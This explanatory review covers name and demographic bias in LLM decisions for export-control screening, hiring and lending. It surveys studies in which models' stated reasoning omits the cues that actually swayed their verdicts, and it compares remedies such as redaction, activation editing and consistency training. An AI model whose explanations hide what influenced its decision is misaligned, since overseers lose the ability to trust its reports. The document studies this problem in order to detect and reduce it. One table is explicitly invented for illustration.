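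Several researchers credit alignment training with reducing bias. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache found that the university named in an application changed models' scores by 0.297 points on a ten-point scale, while the apparent origin of the applicant's name had no statistically significant effect. They conclude that alignment training has eliminated measurable discrimination by name but not by institution. Basu and Chakraborty give the same explanation for the low demographic flip rates they found. Neither study compared a model before and after this training, so both explanations are untested.

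The direction of some biases is a better clue to their cause. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for biases that models don't mention in their reasoning when they make hiring, lending and university admissions decisions. Every statistically significant gender bias of this kind favoured women, and every racial or ethnic one favoured minorities. If models had simply absorbed past discrimination from their training text, we would expect at least some of these biases to go the other way. Later training is a plausible cause, but the experiment didn't isolate its effect.

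A direct test would run the same paired inputs through a model before and after its later training. If the Saudi partner made a difference only after that training, the training would be the likely cause. Models that have had only the first stage of training often don't follow instructions, so the tester would compare the probabilities they assign to "yes" and "no" as the next word.

Simbeck and Mahran's data include one such comparison, in which the overlap between Islam and violence was 22% above average in Gemma-2-9B and 10% above average in the version trained to follow instructions. However, the two versions required different sparse autoencoders, which could account for the difference. Associations may also move within a model during further training. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) cites earlier work that located demographic and gender bias inside GPT-2 and Llama-2 and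 found that further training could shift its location.

An easier test would be to add a third answer, "refer to an officer". A model should often switch to this answer if it had been answering "yes" out of caution, but should keep answering "yes" if it treats the partner as proof that the technology is listed.

### An answer to a different question

Confusion between the two questions is the easiest cause to test. The original prompt didn't specify which one the models should answer, so a tester can ask each separately and define it in the prompt. If the Saudi partner changes only the answers to the licence question, and only where the law treats the destinations differently, the original wording probably caused the reaction to the partner's name.

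Combining this with the test for guessing takes four versions of the prompt, each run once with a Saudi partner and once with a Dutch one. The results below are invented to illustrate this.

| Extra "yes" verdicts with the Saudi partner | Role not stated | Role stated |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 20 points | 12 points |
| List question only | 8 points | 0 points |

Stating the role removes eight points whichever question the model answers, and asking only the list question removes twelve points whether or not the record states the role. Guessing and confusion would then both contribute. If eight points had remained in the last cell, association or caution would be the likely source.

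Without such tests, the models' written explanations are the only clue to the cause. Among the reasons Alotaibi and colleagues reported, the concern about military end use is consistent with guessing, and confusion alone does not easily explain why models reclassified the technology as dual-use. These explanations are useful evidence only to the extent that they reveal what influenced the models' verdicts.

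### One résumé, two explanations

In their hiring experiment, Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the reasons Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o gave when these models showed a significant bias. They searched the reasons for keywords and had GPT-4o review them. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length. Its decision on 63 résumés depended on whether the name and pronouns suggested a Black or White candidate, or a woman or a man, but it never acknowledged this in its reasoning.

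In one printed example, Claude 4 Sonnet assessed the same résumé under the names "Tamika Williams" and "Todd Baker". Both explanations mention the candidate's engineering degree, leadership and long experience in information technology, and both list a military background and an unpolished résumé as concerns. The model called Williams "interview-worthy despite some format issues" but rejected Baker partly because of his "outdated resume format".

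The paper's abstract says that biases from college affiliations also remain invisible in the models' reasoning. The college names changed decisions by an average of about 2.4 points in Gemma-2 27B, 2.6 in Gemma-3 27B and 7.6 in both Gemma-3 12B and Mistral Small 24B. But the checks of reasoning that Karvonen and Marks report concern names and pronouns, and were done on other models, so we don't know whether a model would mention the college. It might mention the college more readily than race, because a college is normal to discuss when assessing a candidate.

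This could also explain why the King Saud explanations changed so visibly. Arcuschin and colleagues found that models' explanations mentioned some details that affected their hiring decisions, including geographic proximity and international experience. A foreign partner is an acceptable reason for concern in an export-control review, so it could readily appear in a model's explanation. A famous host university that made a model more lenient might go unmentioned, since "Oxford can be trusted" is a much less acceptable reason for clearing a project.

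### Why a "reasoned" flip can still be an error

Basu and Chakraborty compared the two explanations for each of the 140 flips in their main test, using a language-inference model, which judges whether one text follows from another. They classed a flip as "spurious" if the explanations implied each other even though the decisions differed, and as "reasoned" otherwise. By this definition, 80% of the flips were reasoned and 20% spurious.

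The label "reasoned" is misleading because it means only that the two explanations differed. For example, a model might recommend buying a company's shares in the version with a bank's analyst because "strong growth justifies the price", but recommend holding them in the version with a blogger because "the price already reflects the growth". Neither explanation implies the other, so the flip would count as reasoned, even though the growth and the price were the same in both versions. The Williams and Baker explanations would very probably count as reasoned too.

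The comparison also can't show that the flips were due to bias rather than chance, which is what Basu and Chakraborty intended it to show. A model that changes its decision at random still has to justify the new one, and will usually give a different reason. They could have checked for this by classifying the flips that occur when a model receives the same input twice. If about 80% of those were also "reasoned", the 80% figure would not be evidence of bias.

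A changed explanation justifies a changed verdict only if it cites a fact that the edit changed and that is relevant under the rule. Suppose the edit adds a Saudi university to the project. A model could justify a different answer to the licence question by saying that no open licence covers this destination, but not by saying that the technology is dual-use, because the edit didn't change the technology.

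### Experiments with planted hints

The main experiments on this problem add a hint to a question and check whether the model's explanation mentions using it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added misleading cues to reasoning problems, such as an expert's supposed answer or a pattern in the position of the correct options. The cues swayed the models' answers, but the step-by-step explanations never mentioned them.

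In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether two models trained to reason at length would acknowledge the hints that influenced them. According to Young's summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so detail is not evidence that an explanation is honest.

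Young extended the test to 12 openly available models, giving them 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in the smallest share of its cases (39.7%) and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in the largest (89.9%). Training method and model family predicted this share better than model size did.

A keyword search also found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning that models produced before answering, but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. In either case, a compliance officer who sees only the final answer will miss much of the reasoning.

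These rates also depend on the method used to judge whether a model has acknowledged a hint. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, two of the methods agreed hardly more often than they would by chance.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the usual interpretation of omitted hints, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning them. The researchers told three small models that "a Stanford professor" favoured a particular answer, and studied the cases where a model switched to that answer. They add that checking whether an explanation mentions the hint can also mislead in the other direction, because a model can mention a hint that didn't influence its reasoning. If a model lists the real steps of its argument but omits what prompted it, its explanation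 is incomplete rather than false. This distinction matters less in an audit of partner names, because the auditor needs to find what was omitted.

These rates can't be applied directly to export control. The planted hints pointed to a particular answer and had nothing to do with the subject of the question, whereas a partner is part of the case. The same model's rate can also vary greatly with the type of hint. Young describes an experiment on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

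### Searching for influences that models don't mention

Arcuschin and colleagues developed a method for finding hidden influences without the tester having to guess them in advance. One language model reads 30 sample cases and proposes details that might affect the decision, such as an applicant's religion or writing style. A model then writes two versions of each test case, one with the detail and the other without it or with its opposite. The model under test decides both versions and gives its reasons.

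The method reports a detail as a hidden bias if the flips favour one version significantly more often than the other, after correction for the number of details tested, and the model cites the detail as a reason in at most 30% of the flipped pairs. Merely repeating the detail doesn't count as citing it.

The researchers tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The hidden biases they found changed approval rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Most involved gender, race or ethnicity, but some involved details researchers seldom test. For example, both Gemma models approved more loans when the application had a formal tone. An export-control screener might similarly react to the style of a project description.

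Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing a high debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other on the grounds that creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across all 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

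Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related detail in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In university admissions, it sometimes cited an applicant's background as a point in their favour. In lending, it called such details irrelevant, which the method also counts as mentioning them. A model that writes "the partner's nationality is irrelevant" could therefore be counted as transparent even if the nationality affected its judgment.

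When the researchers secretly instructed Gemma 3 27B to be biased, the method detected 85% of the biases. But it can find only biases that the first model proposes, and it doesn't determine whether an influence is improper. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect of a detail, so a legitimate reason that a model didn't mention would also count.

### What an auditor can learn without a paired run

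Suppose an auditor reads the explanations for 100 "yes" verdicts, 20 of which were caused by the partner's name. The auditor would find five of the 20 if the model acknowledges the name as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged its hints, and 18 if it does so at the rate of the most forthcoming model in Young's test. Without a paired run, the auditor can't tell which rate applies. Some of the other 80 explanations may also mention the partner, even though those verdicts would have been the same without the name.

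The absence of suspicious remarks is therefore weak evidence that names don't matter. Each explanation may also be acceptable when read alone, since a high debt ratio is a sensible reason to refuse a loan and a good credit record is a sensible reason to grant one. A reader would have to compare Claude's two decisions to see the problem.

Explanations are more useful for finding errors of law. If a model writes that a sonar is on the control list because a partner is Saudi, the officer can reject that reasoning without knowing whether it produced the verdict. The officer can also check whether the model compared the right performance figures with the right thresholds. If a model's explanations repeatedly mention a partner's "defence links", a tester would have reason to run pairs of prompts that add or remove those links while keeping the country the same.

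## What makes a model's verdict depend less on names?

The easiest remedy is to tell the model in the prompt to disregard the partner's name. In experiments on hiring and similar decisions, such instructions often failed. Hiding the name from the model works better, but it can also remove information that an officer needs. Nobody appears to have tested these remedies by swapping partners in an export-control record, so most of the evidence comes from other tasks.

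### Telling the model to ignore the name

Karvonen and Marks tried four anti-bias instructions in their hiring experiment. In the shortest, they reminded the model that discrimination is illegal. In another, they told it that race and gender must not influence the decision, and ruled out both favouring and harming disadvantaged groups. A third was to check its assessment for hidden assumptions. The longest was a short essay on fair hiring, with a warning that a screening system might consistently favour one group.

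Despite these instructions, gaps appeared once the prompt described a real employer. They reached up to 15 percentage points for some combinations of model, employer and instruction. The gaps favoured Black candidates and women, even though two of the instructions warned against favouring any group. Every prompt contained one of the four instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how large the gaps would have been without them.

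Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested whether such instructions make a model answer as it would without the information. They wrote each of 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, in eight versions that varied the person's race and gender. A ninth version mentioned neither and served as the blind condition. The table shows the average distance between a model's answers and its blind answers, in log-odds of a "yes".

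| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Instruction to estimate its answer without them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A redacted copy, later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

A distance of 1.34 would move an evenly balanced answer to 79% or 21% "yes", and a distance of 3.85 would move it to 98% or 2%.

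The instructions shrank some of the average preferences between groups, though both models still favoured Black applicants under the first three. They moved the answers further from the blind ones partly because they changed the answers for everybody. Both models leaned more towards "yes" when told to ignore race and gender than they did when blind. An instruction to ignore the partner could similarly make a screener flag more or fewer projects, whoever the partner was. Both versions of a pair would shift together, so a paired test would miss the change. Testers therefore also have to compare the overall flag rate with that of a blind run.

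In the last row of the table, the conversation contained a correctly redacted copy of the case, and the user told the model to think only about that copy. Race and gender no longer had a statistically significant effect, but the answers were still far from the blind ones, so a screener that redacts a record and then judges it in the same conversation isn't blind.

### Giving the partner a fixed place in the decision

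The five-step prompt that Alotaibi and colleagues used in Stage 5 raised both models' accuracy, but it doesn't hide the partner. The first step, on whether anything leaves the UK, includes collaborators, overseas travel and students abroad. The second step, on military intentions, also covers collaborators. A model that associates Saudi Arabia with weapons could therefore answer "yes" at the second step, which would end the process with a recommendation to contact the export-control office.

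Fixed steps do make such an error easier to locate. The Oxford project already had an American partner, so the answer to the question about exports should be the same with or without King Saud University. If the model gave a separate answer at every step, a tester could compare the Saudi and Dutch versions and see where the answers diverged. A difference at the question about military intentions would suggest that the model was suspicious of the partner. A difference in whether the technology is on the UK list would be an error, but the fourth step also covers sanctioned entities, so someone would have to split that step before a tester could detect the error.

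Fixed steps take a lot of work to write. Alotaibi and colleagues report that Stage 5 needed more expert involvement than any other stage. They suggest supplying the control list, as in Stage 2, for ordinary cases and reserving the expert for difficult ones. Supplying the list hardly improved accuracy, so a university that followed this advice would save effort mainly by accepting more errors.

### Letting the model fill in a form and a program decide

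Basu and Chakraborty tested a more radical approach, in which the model extracts facts into a fixed form and a short program makes the decision from the form. In their lending example, the model rates an applicant's credit as good, fair or poor, employment as stable or unstable, and debt relative to income as low, medium or high. The program gives two points for good credit and one each for stable employment and low debt, and approves the loan at two points or more. The form has no space for a name, so the program can't use one in its decision.

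The table gives the flip rates across all ten kinds of decision and all three kinds of swap.

| Model | Model decides | Program decides |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.3% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
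| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% | 6.2% |

Seven of the nine models flipped less often with the program, and Kimi-K2.5 didn't flip at all in 473 pairs. Basu and Chakraborty attribute GPT-5.2's increase to inconsistent extraction, but it may also be chance. The published interval implies about 1,500 pairs with the program and 300 without it. With those numbers, a difference this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

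The name can still influence the decision through the form. For example, an applicant with a stable job and high debt gets three points and the loan if the model rates their credit history as good, but one point and a refusal if it rates the same history as fair. A model that slightly favors one name over another can therefore change the outcome, and the program cannot detect it.

Letting a program make the decision can backfire, as it did in college admissions. Authority swaps flipped 0.9% of admission decisions when the models decided for themselves and 12.2% when the program decided. For framing swaps, the rate rose from zero to 16.3%. Basu and Chakraborty discuss these figures as residual bias, but there was almost none to begin with, so the pipeline probably created most of it, unless the ten admission cases in the original test were unusually clear. With a fixed cut-off, a small change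 of label may change a decision that an overall judgment would have left the same.

After finding five flips in 300 pairs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers revised the extraction instructions to try to prevent them, and then found four. They report a cumulative reduction of 78%, but the revision accounts for only one flip of that reduction.

Names seem to affect a model's output through judgments, such as the labels "good" and "fair". *Bias in the Tails* (2026) separates facts from judgments in hiring by having models summarise a résumé in four sentences, three of them strictly factual. It concludes that names affect how the summaries evaluate the candidate, which then destabilises the hiring decision. An export-control form should therefore require figures, along with the words of the abstract that support them. A reader can check "coverage rate: 650 square metres per second" in seconds,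 whereas the partner's name can influence a rating such as "military relevance: high". The form also needs a "not stated" option, because a model that has to enter a number may guess one.

Some list entries can't be reduced to numbers. A program can compare a sonar's coverage rate with a threshold, but it can't decide whether a team designed a respirator for defence against biological agents. Someone also has to write the rules and revise them whenever the government changes the list. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that fixed rules can't handle cases nobody foresaw, and they report no accuracy figures for the pipeline.

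### Hiding the names

Redaction replaces each partner's name with a neutral label such as "Partner A" throughout the record and removes the partner's country. If a model sees only the redacted version, in a new conversation, the names can't affect its verdict.

In the most successful part of their experiment, Christian and Mazor gave each model the full case along with an answer from a blind copy of itself. The models mostly adopted the blind answer. Race and gender no longer had a significant effect, and the answers were closer to the blind ones than those of models given no remedy. This method requires an extra call to the model for each case, which slows the answer.

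Those blind answers depended on correct redactions, but the models made mistakes when they had to redact the cases themselves. Told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 never mentioned either explicitly in the text it sent to its copy, but 33% of those texts still contained gendered pronouns, as did 78% of Qwen2.5-7B's. A project record is easier to redact because the partner field lists the names to search for. A person would still need to check the abstract for abbreviations, cities and indirect mentions.

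Clues remain even after every name is removed. An abstract may mention a test site in the Red Sea, or the model may know the project from its training data, as GPT-4o-mini did when it identified who wrote six out of ten anonymised papers. A tester can measure how much the clues reveal by asking the model, in a separate conversation, to guess each partner's country from the redacted text. If the guesses are no better than chance, the clues are probably harmless.

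Even if a model reaches its verdict without seeing the partner's name, the name could still influence the outcome if a second model sees it and can revise the verdict. In another experiment, Christian and Mazor asked models to take sides in a dispute between the user and someone else, and showed them the answer of a copy that didn't know which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 accepted that answer 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% of the time when it didn't.

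The most serious drawback of redaction is that it can remove real warning signs. In the government's worked case, the officer recognised the radar-absorbing material only after learning that the partner was an aerospace company. Redaction would have removed that clue. It can also remove technical evidence, since a machine's maker and model may be the best description of what it does. Redaction should hide an organisation's role as a partner but keep the names of equipment, which is awkward when a partner makes the equipment.

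The rule and the technical detail should stay in the prompt. In *From Regulation to Implementation* (Bücheler, Watson and Richards, 2026), five models drafted the risk assessments that European data protection law requires for some uses of personal data. GPT-4o scored 0.49 out of 1 for including the same items in each run when it had only the text of the legal provision, and 0.77 when it had a list of 21 required items. Most models' drafts also became more complete with the list. But longer prompts made the models worse at another task, producing digital records for batteries in a strict technical format. The share in the correct format fell from 98% when the prompt contained the regulation's text to 5% when it also contained a full template and further instructions. A blind prompt should therefore include the relevant list entry and instructions on what to extract from the abstract, and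 the university should test any further text before adding it.

### Editing the model's internal activity

Instead of changing the text, Karvonen and Marks changed how four openly available models processed it. Their method, affine concept editing, rests on the idea that a model represents an attribute such as race partly as a direction in its internal activity. At each layer of the model, the activity is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. The method has four steps:

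1. Run the model on two sets of invented cases, for example with Black and White applicants, and average the activity for each set. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each component by its standard deviation so that unusually variable components don't dominate, and scale the result to length one. This gives the direction u.
3. Find the neutral point b, halfway between the two averages along that direction: b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).
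4. While the model reads a real case, replace its activity v with v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Suppose one group averages 4 along the direction and the other averages 2, so the neutral point is 3. The edit changes an applicant's value to 3, whether the name originally produced 4.6 or 1.8. It leaves activity at right angles to the direction unchanged. Karvonen and Marks apply the edit at every layer and to every piece of text.

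In the realistic hiring prompts, the edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 percentage points in every case and usually to less than one. It also largely removed the effect of college names, which makes it the best-tested remedy for a cue that redaction might miss.

General ability declined slightly. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by between 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. A cruder edit, which set the activity along the direction to zero, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

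The edit also seems to have made Gemma-3 12B more lenient in general. In the realistic setting, the model's average acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points, from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks say that such changes mainly reflect the correction of bias, but their results don't support this for Gemma-3 12B. The largest gap in their main results was 12 points. Even if the race and gender gaps had both been that large, and the edit had raised everyone to the rate of the most favoured group, the average would have risen by only 12 points. A similar shift in an export-control screener could make it miss more projects it should flag, even if the partner's name no longer affected its verdicts.

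The method needs access to a model's internal activity, so it can't be used on models hosted by companies that don't provide that access. The tester must also know which attribute to neutralise. Nobody knows this for the King Saud result, and an edit aimed at the wrong attribute might change nothing. Neutralising the country would also be a mistake for the licence question, because the answer depends on the destination.

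### Training the model to give consistent answers

Developers can also train a model on paired inputs, one with an irrelevant cue and one without. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this. In the first, the developer records the model's own answer to a question without the cue, then trains it to give the same answer when the cue is present. In the second, the developer trains the model's internal activity to be the same with and without the cue. Neither method needs an expert's answers. For a partner test, the version without the cue would hide the partner and the other would name King Saud University.

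Irpan and colleagues tested both methods on models that tended to agree with a user's wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Both made Gemini 2.5 Flash and several smaller models less likely to agree, without the loss of general ability that came from training on an older model's answers. But both methods only copy the model's existing behaviour. If a screener gives the wrong verdict when the partner's name is hidden, training will teach it to give the same wrong verdict when the name is shown.

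Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) later found a more serious problem in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained two small models with four versions of consistency training, using cues such as "I believe the answer is B". All four versions made the models follow wrong suggestions less often, but correct suggestions lost about as much influence, even on the same questions, because the models had learned to discount the cue in general without learning when it was right.

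The effect also depended on where the cue appeared. All the training cues came before the question. When the researchers put cues at the end of the prompt instead, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the unwanted influence. If this applies to partners, a university could undo the training's benefit by moving the partner field below the abstract. Training with cues in several positions made one method work for cues at the end too, but in one model it halved the benefit for cues at the beginning.

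These cues recommended a particular answer, which a partner's name doesn't do, and the models were far smaller than the best current systems. Still, losing correct cues would be harmful in export control. A model trained to disregard partners might also ignore them on the licence question. For the list question, deleting the partner field is easier and more reliable than training. Training makes more sense for influences that nobody can delete, such as an abstract's writing style.

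Other training methods may be more selective. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, and makes the cue right as often as it is wrong, so following it brings no advantage. The method made Qwen3-4B more accurate when cues were misleading and preserved its performance when they were right. Training on claims about what most people believe also made the model less swayed by appeals to authority. But the rewards depend on knowing the correct answers, so an officer would have to label many projects.

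*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) deals with longer answers, whose wording may reasonably change with a name or pronoun. It requires the model's behaviour, but not its exact wording, to stay the same, and argues that standard reward-based training doesn't enforce this. This requirement would suit a screener that writes reasons, since its explanations should be able to mention "Partner A" or "King Saud University" and otherwise be equivalent.

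### A two-pass screen

These results favour separating the list question from the licence question, and hiding the partner only for the list question. The design below is an inference from these results, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

The technical pass comes first. A program removes the partners, their countries, the host and the department from the record, and replaces any mention of them in the abstract with neutral labels. A person checks the result. In a new conversation, the model receives the redacted record and the relevant list entries, and extracts each performance figure (for the invented sonar, its depth, coverage rate and resolution) with the words that support it. A program compares the figures with the thresholds. Where an entry depends on what the team designed the item for, the model gives a provisional answer and an officer decides. The system then stores the verdict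 as listed, not listed or undetermined, and no later step may change it because of a name.

The partner pass uses the full record and relies little on a language model. A program looks up the partners on the current sanctions lists and other official registers, allowing for variant spellings. An officer resolves near matches by address and registration number. The program also checks whether an open licence covers the journey from the host to each destination, and the officer considers end use and exemptions. Unlisted projects must go through this pass too, because end-use controls and sanctions can apply to them.

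| Technical pass | Partner pass | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Listed | An open licence covers the destination, no concern | Check the licence's conditions and the university's registration |
| Listed | No open licence covers the destination | Check exemptions, then apply for an individual licence |
| Not listed | No concern | Clear the project, subject to spot checks |
| Not listed | Sanctions match or concern about end use | Investigate the partner, leaving the technical verdict as it is |
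| Undetermined | Any | Ask the researchers for the missing figure |

To preserve real warning signs, the officer needs a way to send technical questions back to the model. If the officer learns that a partner makes military aircraft, they could ask, "Does the abstract describe a material that absorbs microwaves?" The model would answer from the redacted record, without being told why the officer asked. If it found such a material, the officer would reopen the technical verdict because of what the abstract says.

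This is less fair to researchers with certain partners, because their projects would get a second reading. Suppose that each reading wrongly flags 10% of unlisted projects and misses 20% of listed ones, and that the errors are independent. If a flag from either reading counts, two readings would miss only 4% of the listed projects but wrongly flag 19% of the unlisted ones. These researchers would face nearly twice as many false alarms. If a question proves useful, the office could reduce the difference by adding it to the standard form for all projects.

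Officers should see the technical record before the partner's name, for the same reason the model should. They should also review a random sample of cleared projects, since otherwise nobody would discover a wrong "no". The model's stated confidence is a poor way to choose which cases they review. Alotaibi and colleagues propose reserving experts for low-confidence cases. But on projects whose status was ambiguous, ChatGPT-4o's average confidence was between 82% and 92%, which is high on their own scale. The model didn't recognise the cases that most needed an expert, although they describe this as good calibration.

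Routine audits would run paired inputs through the whole system whenever someone changes the model, the prompt, the redaction program or the control list. If redaction works, the Saudi and Dutch versions of a project become identical text before the technical pass, which a program can check without a model by comparing the two files. If the texts are identical, any difference between their verdicts in that pass can only be noise. The audit should also include technical edits that ought to change the verdict, such as lowering the sonar's coverage rate. In the partner pass, replacing a Dutch partner with a Saudi one should change the answer only if the licences or the facts about end use differ.
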